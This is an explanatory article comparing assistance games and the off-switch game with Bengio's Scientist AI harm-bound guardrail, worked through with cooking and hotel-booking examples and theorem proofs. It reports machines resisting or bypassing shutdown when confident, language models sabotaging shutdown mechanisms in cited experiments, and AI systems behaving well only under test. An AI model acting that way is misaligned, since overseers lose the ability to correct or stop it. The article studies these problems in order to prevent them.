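# Deferring to Humans or Refusing to Act: How Two AI Designs Turn Uncertainty into Safety

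## Two kinds of uncertainty an AI can have

Assistance games and Scientist AI are two proposals for making AI systems safe by keeping them uncertain. An assistance game is a model in which a machine tries to get a person what they want without knowing what that is, and learns about it from what the person does. Such a machine has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, so this approach relies on deference to a human, who allows or stops the actions the machine proposes. Scientist AI is a design for a predictor without goals, which estimates probabilities by weighing many theories of the world. It relies on refusal, withholding an answer when it estimates that the probability of harm is too high. It can also be attached to another AI system as a safety check and block that system's actions on the same basis, without a human having to judge them at that moment.

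Both stem from the old problem that people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward whenever it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it again. If it treats the reward as the final word, an owner who reaches for the plug is merely an obstacle, but if it treats the reward as a guess about what the owner wants, it can take the owner's action as evidence that the guess was wrong.

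### Prior, posterior and expected utility

A cook has to choose between making a guest a spicy curry or an omelette. The cook does not know whether the guest likes spicy food, but most of their friends do, so the cook puts the chance at 70 per cent. That figure is a prior, the probability a person gives to a possibility before seeing the evidence.

During the starter, the guest pushes the pickled chillies to the side of the plate. Suppose 80 per cent of people who dislike hot food would do this, and 20 per cent of people who like it. The cook multiplies each prior by the matching figure, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "dislikes" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "likes". Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives the posterior, which is the probability after the evidence. The cook now believes there is a 63 per cent chance that the guest dislikes hot food. In general, for a theory τ and data D, P(τ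 | D) is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ).

To decide what to serve, the cook also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. Suppose the curry is worth 10 if the guest likes hot food and −10 if not, while the omelette is worth 0 either way. A dish's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Before the starter, the curry's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is higher than the omelette's. After the starter, it is about −2.6, so the cook makes the omelette. A machine that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is an expected-utility maximiser, the standard model of a rational agent.

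### What people want and how the world works

In the chilli example, the cook is unsure about the guest's tastes. Now suppose the guest has a peanut allergy and the cook has a jar of sauce with no label. The cook knows the guest wants to avoid an allergic reaction, but doesn't know whether the sauce contains peanuts.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the first papers on assistance games, distinguished "objective" from "normative" information in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. Objective information concerns how the world will unfold, including in response to one's own actions, and normative information concerns how to value the different ways it might. A machine cannot get both in the same way. A laboratory test can settle what is in a jar, but normative information is harder to get. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a pattern of firing neurons that reliably predicts what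 a person does next. An observer can work out that the pattern causes the behaviour, but it could be the anticipation of ice cream or the trigger of a tic that the person would love to be rid of. The observer cannot tell which without some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their wishes.

The two kinds of uncertainty overlap in practice. The word "harm" needs interpretation, and in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) include doubts about its meaning in the theories that their predictor weighs, alongside doubts about physical cause and effect. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's wishes may still lack some fact that the person has, and so may head for a disaster the person can see coming. Even so, the crucial unknown is the human's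 utility function in assistance games and the theory of the world in Scientist AI.

### Where the two designs come from

Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the basic assistance game in June 2016. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring from people's behaviour the reward they are pursuing. But a robot should not simply adopt that reward as its own. If it watches someone's morning routine, it should learn to make coffee for them, not to want coffee itself. Their game therefore gives the human and the robot the same reward, defined by a parameter θ that determines how good each outcome is. The human knows θ and the robot has only a prior over it, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. The same researchers then applied the idea to shutdown in the off-switch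 game, a one-step model in which a robot chooses to act, to switch itself off, or to wait while a human decides. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, and doubted that the methods of the time could track uncertainty well enough to make a dangerously capable system safe.

Scientist AI began with a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. He proposed systems that resemble an ideal theoretical scientist, forming theories but not acting in the world by themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a research plan with two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to give the probability of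 an answer to a question. The prior strongly favours short theories, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to write down starts with a prior 1,024 times smaller. The paper proposes using the system as a guardrail that estimates the harm of another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero opened in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, intends to use the system first as a guardrail, and plans to demonstrate working products in 2027. The governments of Canada and Germany have since put in CAN$300 million, as The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

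The two programmes have more in common than their vocabulary suggests. Bengio and colleagues discuss how small errors in a goal grow with a system's abilities. Their remedy is to keep the AI suitably uncertain about the world, "including human intentions", and have it act conservatively in view of that uncertainty. They note that the general approach is not new, citing the 2016 assistance-game work and a 2017 follow-up by Smitha Milli and colleagues. They add that it still needs advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning, which is much the same gap that Hadfield-Menell had pointed to. Their guardrail can even hand an ambiguous case to a human, so the refusal design also allows for deference.

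### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

It is tempting to think that an unsure machine will be a careful one. For an expected-utility maximiser this is false.

Before the starter, the curry scored 4, and three cooks could give it that score for different reasons. The first is certain that the curry is worth exactly 4 to the guest. The second, the cook from before, sees a 70 per cent chance that it is worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth minus 10. The third has a guest with much stronger likes and dislikes, and sees a 52 per cent chance of 100 and a 48 per cent chance of minus 100. The average is 4 in each case and the omelette is worth 0, so all three serve the curry. The third cook acts just as the certain one does, despite knowing that there is an almost even chance of disaster.

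A dislike of risk does not make the argument work, because the utilities already include it. A cook who dreads a ruined evening should score it at minus 30 instead of minus 10, and then the omelette is the better choice. Once the utilities are right, the spread around the average has no further effect on the choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a general result in their off-switch paper: an agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward function can replace the distribution of possible rewards with their average without changing its behaviour. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over every possible reward parameter θ, of P(θ) × U(a; θ). That sum is itself a single utility function of a, so maximising expected utility under uncertainty is the same calculation as maximising this average function with complete confidence.

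The founding paper on assistance games, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives an example in which a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1, and the robot starts out considering every value equally likely. It expects the human to make two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if θ is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the human makes two staples, the robot then considers every value from zero to one third equally likely. Since it will get no more information, its best policy is to act as though θ were exactly one sixth.

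Averaging is harmless here because 90 staples is the best choice for every θ in that range. If the human had made one of each, averaging could have led to a worse choice. The posterior would run from one third to two thirds, and the robot, with no way to use that uncertainty, would act as though θ were one half. It would make 50 of each, worth 50 to the human. If the true θ were 0.35, 90 staples would have been worth 58.5.

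So a designer who wants uncertainty to make a machine cautious has to change something else in the set-up. Assistance games change what the machine can learn. If the cook can ask the guest before serving, only a guest who likes curry gets it, and the expected utility rises from 4 to 0.7 × 10 = 7. For the guest with violent tastes, it rises from 4 to 52. The spread of possible utilities, which made no difference before, now determines how much the cook gains by asking. In the off-switch game, the human's choice to allow or stop the action serves as the guest's answer, and the robot can gain by waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this requires both doubt about the action's value and human behaviour that carries information about that value. If the human's behaviour carries no such information, waiting is no better than tossing a coin to decide whether to proceed.

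The pessimistic version of the guardrail replaces the average harm estimate with the pessimistic harm bound, which is the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. Suppose the cook with the jar holds two theories about it. With probability 95 per cent, the maker still uses the old recipe, which is free of peanuts. With probability 5 per cent, the recipe has changed, and the sauce has a 60 per cent chance of causing a reaction. The average harm estimate is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 per cent, so a cook who refuses to serve anything above 10 per cent would open the jar. The same cook would leave it shut if using the pessimistic harm bound, which is 60 per cent.

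Bengio and colleagues motivate the bound by imagining a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. An equal vote works as long as the majority agrees with that member, but if that member is in a worried minority, the vote will approve a harmful action. The most worried member's forecast of harm can never be lower than the correct member's. Relying on that forecast requires somebody to decide which theories are too improbable to count, since there is always some far-fetched theory under which a glass of water is deadly. A number called the plausibility cutoff determines which theories are excluded.

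LawZero's latest formal work, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), averages over theories instead of taking this pessimistic step. Its guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it abstains, and withholds the output if acting raises the probability by more than a threshold. The prediction approximates the posterior average, so apart from any margin for approximation error, a 5 per cent chance that the recipe carries a 60 per cent risk of harm counts the same as a certain 3 per cent risk. "Scientist AI" therefore covers two rules that treat disagreement among theories differently, and an argument for the pessimistic rule does not automatically support the averaging one.

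### What "sturdy" means

Either design can look good in theory under the conditions that suit it. A protection is robust if it still works when those conditions no longer fully hold.

Learning weakens this protection because it reduces the uncertainty that the protection depends on. A robot that is nearly sure what its owner wants gains little by waiting for the owner's decision. Human error also weakens the protection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child turn it off.

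Wrong assumptions may be harder to repair. Filan remarked in the interview that one can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from having left out the true hypothesis. Leaving it out gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayesian learning. Both designs therefore rely on realizability, the assumption that the true theory, or the true human utility, starts with a probability above zero.

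Commercial pressure also makes these safeguards weaker than their mathematics suggests. Waiting for a human takes time and refusing loses business, so developers have good reason to loosen the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that developers who feel the pressure of competition will be less cautious.

The last problem is imperfect training. The theorems describe ideal reasoners with exact posteriors, but engineers train neural networks that only approximate them. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues covers hidden goals inside the predictor, but not harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power. A reliable safeguard would have to work despite those errors too.

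## The case for deference: a machine unsure of our wishes gains by letting us decide

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the remark at the start of their off-switch paper, then ask whether a capable machine would let people turn it off.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goals give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve them once it is off. Some people had argued that a machine would have no such reason unless somebody programmed it to value its own survival. Russell's version of Omohundro's point is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is sure its job is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to guard its off switch, even without a survival instinct.

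In the off-switch game, the robot's objective is to maximize the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. Under some conditions, this uncertainty gives the robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

### The robot's three moves

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* illustrates the game with a hotel booking, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Let U be the utility of the booking to Alice. She knows U and Rob does not. Rob has three possible moves:

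- It can act, which means booking the hotel without asking. Disabling the off switch belongs here too, because it bypasses human oversight.
- It can wait, which means telling Alice what it proposes and letting her allow or stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

The payoffs are the same for Alice and Rob, since Rob's objective is her utility.

| Rob's move | Payoff if Alice would stop the booking | Payoff if Alice would allow it |
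|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting and waiting have different payoffs only if Alice would stop the booking, in which case waiting yields 0 and acting yields U. So waiting is better if the bookings she would stop tend to be bad.

To make this exact, let π(U) be the chance that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Waiting then has an expected utility of E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. On its own, the robot would act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if E[U] is negative, so its best solo choice is worth max{E[U], 0}. The deference incentive is the difference:

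Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

When Δ is positive, the robot does best by waiting for the human to decide, but when Δ is negative, it does better by acting at once or shutting itself down without consulting the human.

In Russell's example, Rob considers every value of U between −40 and 60 equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Alice has a 60 per cent chance of liking the hotel, and when she does, the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking her first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

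### Why a rational human is worth waiting for

In this game, a rational human allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative. By Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper, if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The proof starts with a single value of U. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the larger of U and 0. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so waiting is at least as good as either. Since this holds for every value of U, it also holds on average, so E[max{U, 0}] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good for the robot as the better of the two choices it could make alone, and Δ cannot be negative.

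For the strict part, compare waiting with each alternative. Waiting beats acting by the losses that the human prevents, which come to the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss. It beats switching off by the gains that the human lets through, which come to the probability that U is positive times the average gain. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

Δ = min{Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]}

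If the value could be either positive or negative, both amounts are above zero, and so is Δ. In the hotel example, the prevented losses are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the gains are 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is again 8.

The proof doesn't depend on how the robot distributes probability over the possible values, and it holds even if the robot is very confident. Neth gives a version in which Rob considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, and is therefore 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, while asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob gains only half a unit by asking, and the gain would shrink as Rob learned more about her tastes.

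If Rob gave no probability to a bad outcome, the prevented losses would be zero and so would Δ. Rob would then be indifferent between asking Alice and booking, and would book without asking her if asking had even the slightest drawback.

### The human's decision as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result in decision theory, that the expected value of information is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967. Suppose an agent has to choose among several options and can first learn, at no cost, which of several events has happened. Whatever it learns, the option it would have chosen in ignorance is still available. So the best option after learning is at least as good, by the agent's updated beliefs, as the old favourite. Averaging over the possible events gives the theorem:

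Σ P(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

The sum is over the events E, and each maximum is over the options f. This is also why the cook in the earlier example gained by asking the guest about curry.

In the off-switch game, Rob learns from a rational Alice's choice whether U is positive or negative. If she allows the booking, Rob can conclude that it is good for her and would itself choose to go ahead. If she stops it, Rob can conclude that it is bad for her and would drop the plan even without an off switch. Obeying her therefore gives the same result as learning her decision and then choosing freely.

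A lightning strike can also cut the robot's power, but it carries no information about whether the action is good. Suppose lightning leaves the robot running with a fixed probability p, however good or bad the action is. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U] and so can never beat the better of the two. If Rob's booking depended on a fair coin toss, waiting would be worth 5 instead of 10, and Δ would be −5. A robot with a promising plan should therefore protect itself from lightning but let a sensible owner switch it off.

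The distinction also separates the off-switch game from an earlier proposal. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a given utility function so that an agent would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They get a similar result in their own game when they replace the human's choice with a random one.

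The analogy with Good's theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real machines will satisfy these assumptions. Some other decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following one can have reason to turn down free information because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated machine should assign some probability to updating incorrectly.

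How much this weakens the case depends on what happens after the human answers. Neth grants that the problem of unwelcome information arises if the robot hears the answer and then makes its own choice. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, the human's decision takes effect without any further choice by the robot. For every value of U, a rational human's decision is then at least as good as acting, so even a robot that focuses on the worst case has no reason to bypass the human. Human error is a more serious problem for the case.

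### A robot without doubt

In the first case, the human is fallible and the robot is certain of U, so the definition needs no average over U and becomes Δ = π(U)U − max{U, 0}.

- If U is zero or more, this comes to −(1 − π(U))U. Waiting costs the robot the value of the action whenever the human wrongly stops it.
- If U is negative, it comes to π(U)U. Waiting costs the robot the harm of the action whenever the human wrongly allows it.

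Neither expression can be greater than zero. Unless U is exactly zero, Δ reaches zero only if the human always makes the right choice. The off-switch paper reaches the same conclusion, although its printed equation appears to pair each expression with the wrong sign of U. As printed, the equation would make Δ non-negative for any human.

So if Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, and she mistakenly stops good proposals one time in twenty, asking her lowers the expected value by 0.5, and Rob should book without asking. Rob is then reasoning like the coffee-fetching robot, except that its goal is the human's utility. This is harmless if Rob's certainty is justified, but if it has misjudged what Alice wants, its certainty leads it to bypass the person who could have corrected it.

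### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore look at a robot that is uncertain and a human who is fallible. Their human is "noisily rational", which means that mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. The chance of allowing an action follows a curve:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone the human is. With β at 10, the human allows an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth 50 more than 99 per cent of the time. The human becomes perfectly rational as β falls towards zero, and the decision becomes a coin toss as β grows without limit.

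Theorem 2 gives the deference incentive for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much the chance of permission rises when the action gets slightly better. A correction is any human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, so the human corrects it by stopping the action. If μ is negative, the human corrects it by allowing the action.

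The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution. For a smooth function f, E[U f(U)] equals μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. With f = π, this makes waiting worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot's best solo choice is worth μ, so the gain from waiting is σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance that the human stops the action. If μ is negative, the best solo choice is worth 0, so the gain is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], where E[π] is the chance that the human allows the action.

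The quantity |μ| × Pr(correction) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were just as frequent but fell at random. The quantity σ²E[π′] is what it expects to gain because people's corrections are not random. The slope π′ measures how closely the human's decision tracks the value of the action, and the variance σ² measures how much that value might differ from the robot's estimate. If either is close to zero, the human's judgement adds little. If people tended to stop good actions more often than bad ones, the average slope would be negative and the robot would never gain by waiting.

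When μ is zero, the robot has no preference between acting and switching off, so it gains by consulting anyone whose judgement is even slightly better than chance.

The toddler in the driverless car is the other extreme. The car is almost certain that it should drive safely to preschool, so the variance is tiny. Whether the toddler presses a big red button has almost nothing to do with how well the car is driving, so the slope is nearly flat. Deferring to the toddler would therefore bring little benefit and a large loss from interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the problem is the child's limited reasoning, and that their argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

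Numbers make the trade-off easier to see. A convenient model of human error comes from Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. Their human compares two options with a random, normally distributed error in the sense of how good each one is. If the combined error has standard deviation s, and T stands for √(σ² + s²), Theorem 2 becomes:

Δ = (σ²/T) × φ(μ/T) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/T)

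Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The table applies the formula to four invented cases. The belief about the hotel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, close to the spread in Russell's example.

| Case | Robot's belief (μ, σ) | Human's error (s) | Chance of a correction | Credit for judgement | Price of corrections | Δ |
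|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, perfect judge | 10, 30 | 0 | 37% | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Hotel, fallible judge | 10, 30 | 40 | 42% | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Hotel, very poor judge | 10, 30 | 100 | 46% | 3.4 | 4.6 | −1.2 |
| Car with a toddler | 50, 5 | 100 | 31% | 0.1 | 15.4 | −15.3 |

In the hotel example, the fallible human's typical error is 40 and Rob's is 30, yet Rob still gains by asking. Given Rob's belief, the human's error can rise to about 73 before Rob does better by deciding alone. A machine can therefore gain by deferring to people who are worse judges than it is, as long as it is unsure enough and their judgement has some connection to what is good for them.

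The last two rows have the same error but very different results. Rob loses little by consulting a very poor judge because it hardly knows what to do itself, while the car loses a lot because it was almost certainly right. An adult would be in the same position as the child if a far more knowledgeable machine regarded them as a toddler.

### What later work changed

Bell-shaped beliefs and smooth error curves make the algebra easy, but real beliefs and real mistakes need not look like that. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both assumptions. They allowed the robot any belief about U and the human any pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers:

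- the probability p that the action is good
- the average gain g if it is good
- the average loss l if it is bad
- the chance r that the human correctly allows a good action
- the chance q that the human correctly stops a bad one.

Their proof gives the value of waiting as p × r × g − (1 − p) × (1 − q) × l. Acting at once is worth p × g − (1 − p) × l. A little rearrangement shows that waiting beats acting when

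(1 − p) × q × l > p × (1 − r) × g

The left side is the harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the good that the human throws away. (Waiting must also beat switching off, which it does easily in the hotel examples.)

For the original hotel, Rob does better by asking Alice if 8q > 18(1 − r). If she is equally reliable with good and bad bookings, she needs to be right a little over 69 per cent of the time. If she stops every bad booking, asking is still better as long as she wrongly stops no more than 44 per cent of the good ones.

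Alice has to be much more reliable for a confident Rob to defer to her. When Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, the condition becomes 0.5q > 40.5(1 − r), and she has to be right almost 99 per cent of the time. Neth reaches the same threshold by supposing that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she deceives herself about what she wants. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob books without asking. At any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot will act without asking.

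Neth's example also shows how deferring to Alice differs from learning from her. With a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, handing her the decision is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book no matter what she said. In line with Good's theorem, the free information does not make Rob worse off. Deferring is worth less because it also means giving up the option to overrule her.

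Neth takes this to undermine the purpose of the game. The game was appealing because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the robot would defer whenever it got them wrong. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, and that may be just as hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues promised deference only to a human who is "not too irrational", and Neth's figures show how demanding that condition becomes once the robot is confident. The figures show that uncertainty does not guarantee deference, but they don't refute the more modest claim that an honestly uncertain robot has a reason to defer to a reasonably competent person.

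Benavoli and colleagues raise two other objections to the 2017 model by Wängberg and colleagues. First, they find it counterintuitive that the model represents a mistaken human as someone trying to minimise their own utility. This does no harm when there are only two options, because every mistake means picking the worse one. Their second, stronger objection is that the robot has a belief about the human but never learns from what the human does.

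They therefore recast the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The human's message is a list of choices between pairs of options. In their example, the human prefers a risotto made with 6.5 units of butter to one made with 3.5. The robot uses such choices to infer a posterior over the human's whole utility function. It then decides whether to introduce a new recipe, keep the old one or let the human choose.

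The main results still hold. A robot never loses by deferring to a rational human. If the human is fallible, a robot with no uncertainty never defers. Whether an uncertain robot defers to a fallible human depends on how uncertain the robot is and how fallible the human is, as in Theorem 2.

The signalling game also adds a penalty for communicating. With any penalty at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Without the penalty, it would be indifferent between deferring and not deferring, and only that indifference kept the switch safe. An uncertain robot still defers if it expects the human's answer to be worth more than the penalty. The human has no reason to lie about their preferences, because the robot is trying to satisfy them. An exception can arise in a single round if the human's errors are random, because a misleading message might then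 happen to produce a better result.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy preferences for the robot to learn from. They compared four ways of estimating the utility. One kept only the best-fitting function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and that robot never deferred. The other three tracked uncertainty with varying precision and led to similar decisions. This is encouraging for engineers who cannot compute exact posteriors, although the problem was small and the robot started with the right kind of model.

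In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the game to two robots, and recover the original game by removing one. With two robots, they find some regions where a robot becomes more inclined to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, which never happens in the original game.

### Why supporters prefer this kind of safety

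Wängberg and colleagues list several other ways to stop a machine from resisting shutdown. Designers can make it indifferent to shutdown, so that it has no reason to resist, but then it also has no reason to keep the off switch working. They can prevent it from learning that shutdown is possible, which is safe only until it finds out. Or they can make it prefer shutdown, so that it turns itself off as soon as it is able to do any damage, though such a machine may do very little work.

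In the off-switch game, the robot's own objective gives it a reason to keep the switch working. Even a clever robot of this kind would not gain by getting around its owner, because it would lose information it needs to do its job. Speaking to other safety researchers in *AI*, Russell (2024) described the aim as finding a mathematical problem whose solution people would be happy with, however well a machine solved it. A machine given a fixed objective becomes more dangerous as it gets better at pursuing a slightly wrong goal. If the machine is solving an assistance game, it should instead become more helpful as it improves, and Russell expects it to defer to people, accept shutdown and leave alone the parts of the world it is not sure they want changed. He added that much work remained before such machines could replace the chatbots of the day.

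The robot also stays useful. Under Theorem 1, waiting is better than switching off whenever there is some chance that the action is good, so an uncertain robot still has a reason to make proposals. In the hotel example, shutting down is worth 0 and asking is worth 18, and Alice gets every booking she wants and no others. But if designers make the robot more uncertain than the evidence supports, it becomes worse at choosing what to propose.

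Some researchers would rather not depend on an incentive. Later in 2025, Benavoli and colleagues extended their work in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), which treats an explicit shutdown command as a separate problem. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Their solution ranks obeying the command strictly above completing the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying the command.

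Such a machine would stop even when it was sure the human was wrong, which is the case where the off-switch game offers the least protection. It would also stop for the toddler. Supporters of assistance games want a machine that can tell a competent owner from a small child, but then the machine has to make that judgement itself.

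## The case for refusal: a predictor unsure of the world blocks what might do harm

A guardrail that refuses blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above the harm threshold, C, no matter who asked for it. Unlike a machine that defers, it doesn't need to judge whether a person is worth listening to.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants such a check on every action because he regards safety tests as spot checks, though he thinks the law should require them. A test can reveal a problem, but passing it proves little because conditions may differ once the system is in use, attackers may find cases the testers missed, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

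### One worried expert is enough

Nobody knows the true probability that an action will do harm, so Bengio and his co-authors look for a number at least that high. In their committee analogy, that number is the most worried member's estimate.

Suppose a committee asks five equally credible experts how likely an action is to cause harm, and rejects anything above 10 per cent. The experts answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 40 per cent. If the committee goes by the average, 9.4 per cent, it approves the action, and if the fifth expert has the correct theory, it has approved a 40 per cent chance of harm. If it goes by the highest estimate, it blocks the action. This second rule will often block safe actions too, but as long as one of the experts is right, it will never approve an action whose true risk is above 10 per cent.

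*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and colleagues published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, replaces the experts with theories and their credibility with posterior probabilities. Each theory predicts what the system will observe and gives a probability of harm for any action in any situation. For a robot, that probability could combine how likely the action is to lead to each possible result with how likely each result is to count as harmful. If carrying a kettle across a room has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a spill, a spill has a 30 per cent chance of hurting somebody, and nothing else can go wrong, the probability of harm is 3 per cent.

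Bengio and colleagues treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, and leave its definition open. Developers do not have to write a formula for harm, but they do need a source of data that carries information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work.

### When the world holds still

The mathematics is simplest when each observation comes independently from the same unchanging source, like repeated tosses of one coin. If the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 as observations accumulate, so from some point on it is always the most probable theory.

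Suppose the true theory that a coin is fair has the same prior as a rival theory that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. After ten heads and ten tails, the true theory is about 87 times as probable as its rival. Each further toss multiplies that ratio by 1.25 on a typical run.

The first harm bound, Proposition 3.3 of the paper, uses this growing lead. For each theory, multiply its posterior by the probability of harm it gives to the proposed action. Call the theory with the largest product τ̃, the true theory τ\*, and the probability of harm under a theory h. Once the true theory is the most probable one, h(τ̃) is at least as high as h(τ\*). The proof takes one line, where D is the data:

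P(τ\* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ\* | D) × h(τ\*)

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one. The right-hand inequality holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P(τ\* | D) gives the bound.

Suppose the cook with the unlabelled jar now has five theories about it instead of two.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a reaction | Product |
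|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, clean factory | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Old recipe, shared machines | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Copy by another maker | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| New recipe with peanut oil | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Peanut sauce in the wrong jar | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The new recipe has the largest product, so the rule puts the risk at 60 per cent. It does not select the peanut sauce, which would be more dangerous but is less probable. Bengio and colleagues call the chosen theory the most cautious one that is still plausible.

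If the jar does contain peanut sauce, 60 per cent is too low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the true theory is not yet the most probable one. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed before it becomes the most probable, and checking whether a guardrail has had enough requires knowing which theory is true.

Independent data are also a poor model of what an AI agent observes, because the agent chooses each action based on what has happened so far, and its actions change what it observes next.

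### Why the truth rarely becomes implausible

Without independent data, the true theory may never become more probable than the alternatives. Two theories can make the same predictions about everything the system will observe but different predictions about harm. For example, one might count harm that happened, and the other only harm that somebody recorded. No amount of ordinary data would then distinguish them.

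The true theory's posterior can fall, but it is unlikely to fall very far below its prior, and this weaker result is enough. The example of the two coin theories shows why. Each theory starts at 50 per cent, so W, defined as 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, starts at 2. If the fair coin lands heads, the true theory's posterior drops to about 38 per cent and W rises to 2.6. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to about 71 per cent and W falls to 1.4. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of W after the toss is still 2.

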